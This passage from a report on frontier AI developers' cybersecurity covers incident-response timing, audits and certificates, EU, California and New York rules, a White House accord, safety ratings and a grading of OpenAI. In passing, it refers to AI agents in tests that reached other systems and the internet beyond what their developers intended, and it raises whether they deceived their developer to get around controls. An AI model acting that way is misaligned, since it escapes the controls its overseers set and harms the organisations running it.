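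Early notice can also mislead readers. OpenAI's announcement in July said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but readers did not learn of the warnings in May and June until 26 August. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the announcement publicity first and an admission second. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI's 37-page report met much of the demand for detail, but it came five weeks later.

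Schneier asks why the US government hasn't charged OpenAI under its computer crime law. Hutchins points out that prosecutors would have to show that someone knowingly broke into a system, which would be hard here. A company that fears prosecution will let its lawyers decide how much to publish in future notices.

### Four times to measure

A company can judge its response to an intrusion by how long it takes to detect, escalate, contain and notify. The table shows these times for the July incident, based on the companies' published timelines.

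| Measure | What to time | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | From the intruder's first action until staff recognise an intrusion | Nine days for the takeover of 26 June | Under 58 hours |
| Escalate | From the first warning until the people leading the response know of it | More than five weeks for the observation in May | Not published |
| Contain | From the alert until the intruder can do nothing more | Over five and a half hours on 19 July just to begin stopping the tests | Under 58 hours |
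| Notify | From learning that others are affected until telling them | Same day for Hugging Face, next day for the public | Public notice three days after the intrusion ended |

A company should measure detection time from the intruder's first action, which staff often find in the logs only weeks later. If it measures from the alert, it leaves out the time the intruder went unnoticed, even if that was a year. It should also report the longest time it took to contain an incident, because the median can be much lower. If nine incidents each take one hour to contain and a tenth takes 200 hours, the median is one hour.

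A short containment time can be misleading because the intruder may return. In its response on 5 July, OpenAI rebuilt a service in less than five and a half hours, but the agents were on the internet again about 47 hours after that. A company should therefore also count how often an intruder returns within 30 days of the response, and reopen the original incident when that happens.

Most companies have too few serious incidents to learn much from these figures, so they need drills. Suppose the 250-person developer from the earlier examples runs one by leaving a decoy key in a research folder. At 03:00 one Saturday, an engineer playing the intruder uses the key from an unfamiliar address. The alert fires at 03:04, and the engineer on call decides at 03:50 that it is real. She wants to disconnect the training cluster, but only the head of research can approve that, and he doesn't answer his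 phone until 08:10. She disconnects it at 08:25.

The response took five hours and 25 minutes, including four hours and 20 minutes spent waiting for permission. A better detection tool could have saved a few minutes at most. From then on, the company lets the engineer on call disconnect the cluster without asking for permission. It also asks for a list of the customers whose documents a real key would have exposed. The list takes until Tuesday because nobody had recorded whose documents were in the folder.

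## Judging a developer's security from outside

The company's managers learned more about its security from that drill than they could have from a certificate, but customers will probably never hear about the drill. Customers, investors and regulators have to rely on what a developer publishes, what it shows them in confidence, and what other people find out. All three are useful, but each proves something narrower than readers tend to assume.

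### What a certificate tests

Business customers usually ask a supplier for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. For SOC 2, an accounting firm checks the company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers the design of the controls as of a single date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. The company assesses its own risks, chooses controls, and explains any omissions from the standard's 93 reference controls. A certification firm does a full audit every three years, with lighter visits in between.

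A company will struggle to get either one if nobody closes former employees' accounts, reviews code changes or keeps logs, so preparing for the audit often makes a young developer safer.

The company decides which systems the auditor examines. A report may cover the product that businesses pay for and leave out the research clusters that store the model weights. The company also largely chooses its own controls, and the auditor checks that they run. If the control is "a manager reviews access to the training cluster every quarter", four signed reviews are enough to pass, even if the manager approved every name without reading it. An auditor could have confirmed that OpenAI's engineers reviewed each change to the sign-in system without checking what a help-forum login could give access to.

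Auditors also work from samples. Suppose 400 people left a company last year and eight of them still have working accounts. An auditor who checks 25 leavers at random has a 59% chance of missing all eight. The company then gets a clean result even though an attacker could use any one of those accounts to get in.

There is also no agreed test on which to base a better certificate. The standards-setters Goldman met in Washington had not settled what it means to measure an AI system's security, or whether guidance should focus on capabilities or outcomes.

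### How much the other evidence proves

| Evidence | What it can establish | What to check before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II report | Chosen controls ran for some months | Whether it covers the weights and research clusters |
| ISO 27001 certificate | The company has a routine for managing risks | The systems covered and the controls left out |
| Published framework | What the company has promised | Whether it names attackers and specific measures |
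| Outside audit against a security level | Whether the defences meet that level | Who paid, and what the auditors could see |
| Penetration-test summary | Skilled people attacked certain systems for a known time | Exclusions, starting access and findings still open |
| Bounty record | Outsiders can report flaws and get paid | Exclusions and the time taken to fix flaws |
| Incident report | What went wrong at least once | Whether anyone else confirms the timeline |

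An outside audit against a stated security level would be the strongest evidence here, and no frontier developer has published one.

Penetration-test summaries are more common, but a clean one is weaker evidence of security than it looks. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of having a serious flaw, and testers would find such a flaw 60% of the time. If they find nothing, that chance falls only to 62%. A summary that lists six flaws, all fixed and retested, may be more reassuring, because it shows that the testers were good and that someone acted on their findings.

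Counts of bounty rewards and incidents are easy to misread. A developer that has published ten incidents may simply be more honest than one that has published none. Outsiders can sometimes check for themselves, as Wiz did when it searched AI companies' public code for leaked keys, but they can lawfully search only what a company has left in public view.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now cover the security of the largest models, or soon will.

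| Rule | Dates | Security duty | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Protect the model and the machines that hold it | Five days for a serious security breach, under the code |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish an approach to securing unreleased weights, and follow it | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
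| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a similar framework | 72 hours |

#### Europe

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The code of practice, published in July 2025, makes this vague phrase more specific. Companies that sign the code must set a security goal naming the attackers they intend to stop, including at least outside criminals and their own insiders. This minimum is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. The code also lists measures such as a register of every device that holds the weights, encryption, and alerts when someone copies the weights to an unapproved machine. Companies can use other measures if they achieve the same result.

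Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the EU AI Act in some other way. The code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download from its security commitment. Since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, the commitment probably no longer applies to many of a developer's older models.

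#### California

SB 53's heaviest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against transfer or modification by insiders and outsiders. They may not make materially misleading statements about whether they are following it.

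The law sets no minimum standard, so a company that promises little has little to comply with. But the state can enforce the promises a company does publish. If a developer says that two people approve every export of the weights, the state can take action if the logs show that only one person approved an export.

SB 53's definition of a reportable incident is a more serious weakness. Theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a flagship model and used it quietly, the developer would have no duty to report the theft. A signatory of the European code would have to report it to the EU within five days. It isn't clear that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would count under SB 53 either. The closest category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater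 risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could dispute whether OpenAI's agents fitted that description.

#### New York

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticised California's law for lacking minimum standards. The group preferred the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature had passed, because it required reasonable cybersecurity protections. Governor Kathy Hochul and the bill's sponsor then negotiated a compromise. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, it replaced much of the text with a version similar to California's law but kept several important provisions.

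The final version of New York's RAISE Act, signed in March 2026, still requires large developers to implement, publish and follow a framework, as Davis Polk explains. Developers must also disclose incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The most important difference between New York's act and California's law may be who enforces each. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the act gives broad rulemaking power to New York's financial regulator, which has enforced cybersecurity rules for almost a decade and may seek a similar lead role in AI. The regulator already requires banks and insurers to appoint a security chief and report serious incidents within 72 hours. If it wrote comparable rules for AI developers,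 New York would have the specific standards that California lacks.

The maximum fines are much larger in the EU than in New York. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50's summary of the amending bill. Eleven incident responders, at the $300,000 each assumed earlier, would cost $3.3 million a year, more than the larger New York fine. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for one that takes in $50 billion.

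### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: controls on frontier models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees everyone else.

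At a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for the controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. All of these deadlines are still ahead. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

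The accord covers only part of security. Its controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack or access other systems in ways their developers did not intend. An auditor who checked that last item thoroughly would examine test environments, network limits and the credentials that agents can reach, and might have found the open internet connection in Irregular's tests. But none of the four layers mentions protecting the weights, customers' data or employees' accounts. A developer could pass its audit even if a forum login still gave access to its employees' coding tools.

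The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord's message as "police yourselves". The task force sounded sterner in October, when it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). When the companies announce their auditors, the scope of the contracts will matter more than who the auditors are. A company could easily include weight storage and sign-in systems, and it would be worth asking any company that leaves them out why it did.

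### What the ratings measure

The AI Safety Index of summer 2026 is the best-known comparison of AI developers. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the domains they knew about, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

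Anthropic scored 2.66 (C+), OpenAI 2.28 (C), Google DeepMind 2.01 (C) and Meta 1.32 (D+), on a scale where an A is 4.0. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, both D−. xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed. The letters can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI got a C+ in the previous edition and missed another by 0.02.

These scores are very weak evidence about security. The institute says it can't assess spending on cybersecurity to protect model weights because companies rarely disclose it. One indicator is called "Bug Bounties for System Vulnerabilities", but its definition covers safety issues specific to the behaviour of AI models, so paying well for a sign-in flaw might not count. Even if it did, raising that indicator from an F to an A would add only 0.11 to the overall score, with equal weights. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the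 summer's break-ins, and it has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful.

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' published safety frameworks, comes closer. Its risk treatment category includes containment, which is largely about controlling who can access a model. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. But the ratings measure how good a company's promises are, and a company with an excellent framework may not have carried it out. AI Lab Watch, run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, has also graded companies on preparing for extreme security, but its latest major update was in September 2025. Customers won't find a rating of how well a developer's defences work.

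### Does disclosure help attackers?

Developers have a reasonable case for keeping some details private. If a company announced that its alarm sounds when 3 gigabytes leave the weight store in a day, a thief would know to take less. A list of unpatched servers would be even more useful to an attacker. Developers also worry about what happens to information they give to governments. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on when agencies may have to publicly disclose information that companies volunteered. The Frontier Model Forum's members already share information about vulnerabilities and threats with each other under a private agreement.

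Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. This principle weakens the case for hiding designs, but it doesn't apply to a list of unpatched servers, which describes mistakes the company hasn't corrected yet.

The usual reply is that auditors and regulators can see the details in confidence, and several arrangements already work this way. Customers read SOC 2 reports under confidentiality agreements. SB 53 lets a developer redact parts of its framework to protect its cybersecurity, but the developer must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. California also exempts incident reports from its public records law. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes a June 2026 order that invites developers to give the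 federal government access to certain models before release, with protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property. That access is for examining models rather than the company's defences, but it shows that developers and officials can handle sensitive material without publishing it.

One problem with confidential audits is that the company usually chooses and pays the auditor and sets the scope, so the Future of Life Institute now asks in its survey about outside evaluators' financial ties to the developer. If the public never learns the result, it still has to trust the company.

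A short public statement would deal with most of this. It could give the security level the company aims for, the auditor's name, the systems covered, the date, and the number of serious findings open for more than 90 days. An attacker would learn little from it. A bad result is the hardest case, because announcing that a company can't stop criminals may attract them. The auditor could give the company 90 days to fix the problems, as security researchers do with flaws, and then publish the result even if the fixes weren't finished.

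### Grading one developer on six questions

Until such statements exist, an outsider can grade a developer on its public record. OpenAI is a good subject because its record is unusually full. In the table below, "shown" means that someone outside the company has confirmed the point, anyone can check it in a public document, or the company has admitted something unflattering. "Asserted" means that the only evidence is the company's word.

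| Question | Shown | Asserted | Unknown | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a named person run security, with authority? | A security chief appointed in 2024; a board committee on safety and security | Staff on duty may end an experiment | Whether the security chief can block a launch | Fair |
| Has it stated a target level? | No concrete security measures in its 2025 framework for models that could help terrorists | Nothing specific | Which attackers it now plans to stop | Poor |
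| Has an outsider tested that level? | Hacktron reached its internal code in July 2026 | Outside firms test its defences | What they tested and found | Unproven |
| How fast does it patch? | Sign-in flaw fixed in about 14 hours; first Codex patch within a week | Nothing specific | Typical and longest times | Unproven |
| How fast does it respond? | More than five and a half hours from an alert to starting to stop the tests | Doubtful activity now pauses after 30 minutes | Times in any drill since | Poor |
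| Does it disclose incidents? | Silence for 15 months about a 2023 breach; one day in July 2026 | Nothing that changes the grade | Breaches that nobody has published | Fair |

Someone else could reasonably move some of these grades by a step. The patch times are good, but they come from two flaws that outside researchers chose to publicise, and a company may well patch faster when it expects publicity. The response grade is based on OpenAI's own timeline, which is credible because it makes the company look bad. If OpenAI published the results of a surprise drill under its new rules, that grade could rise quickly.

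Averaging the six grades would be a mistake, because a good disclosure record can't make up for an unprotected route to the weights. Averaging would also reward developers for publishing nothing, since they would get six "unproven" grades and no "poor", which might look better than OpenAI's result. A customer comparing suppliers should therefore treat "unproven" as a reason to withhold sensitive data until the supplier provides evidence.

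Much of that evidence would be easy to provide. A letter from an outside tester, naming the level and the systems tested, could settle two of the questions. The developer should already have its typical and longest patch times on record. A customer negotiating a large contract can ask for both the letter and the patch times under a confidentiality agreement. If the developer won't say how long it takes to patch a serious flaw, the customer should assume it takes months.
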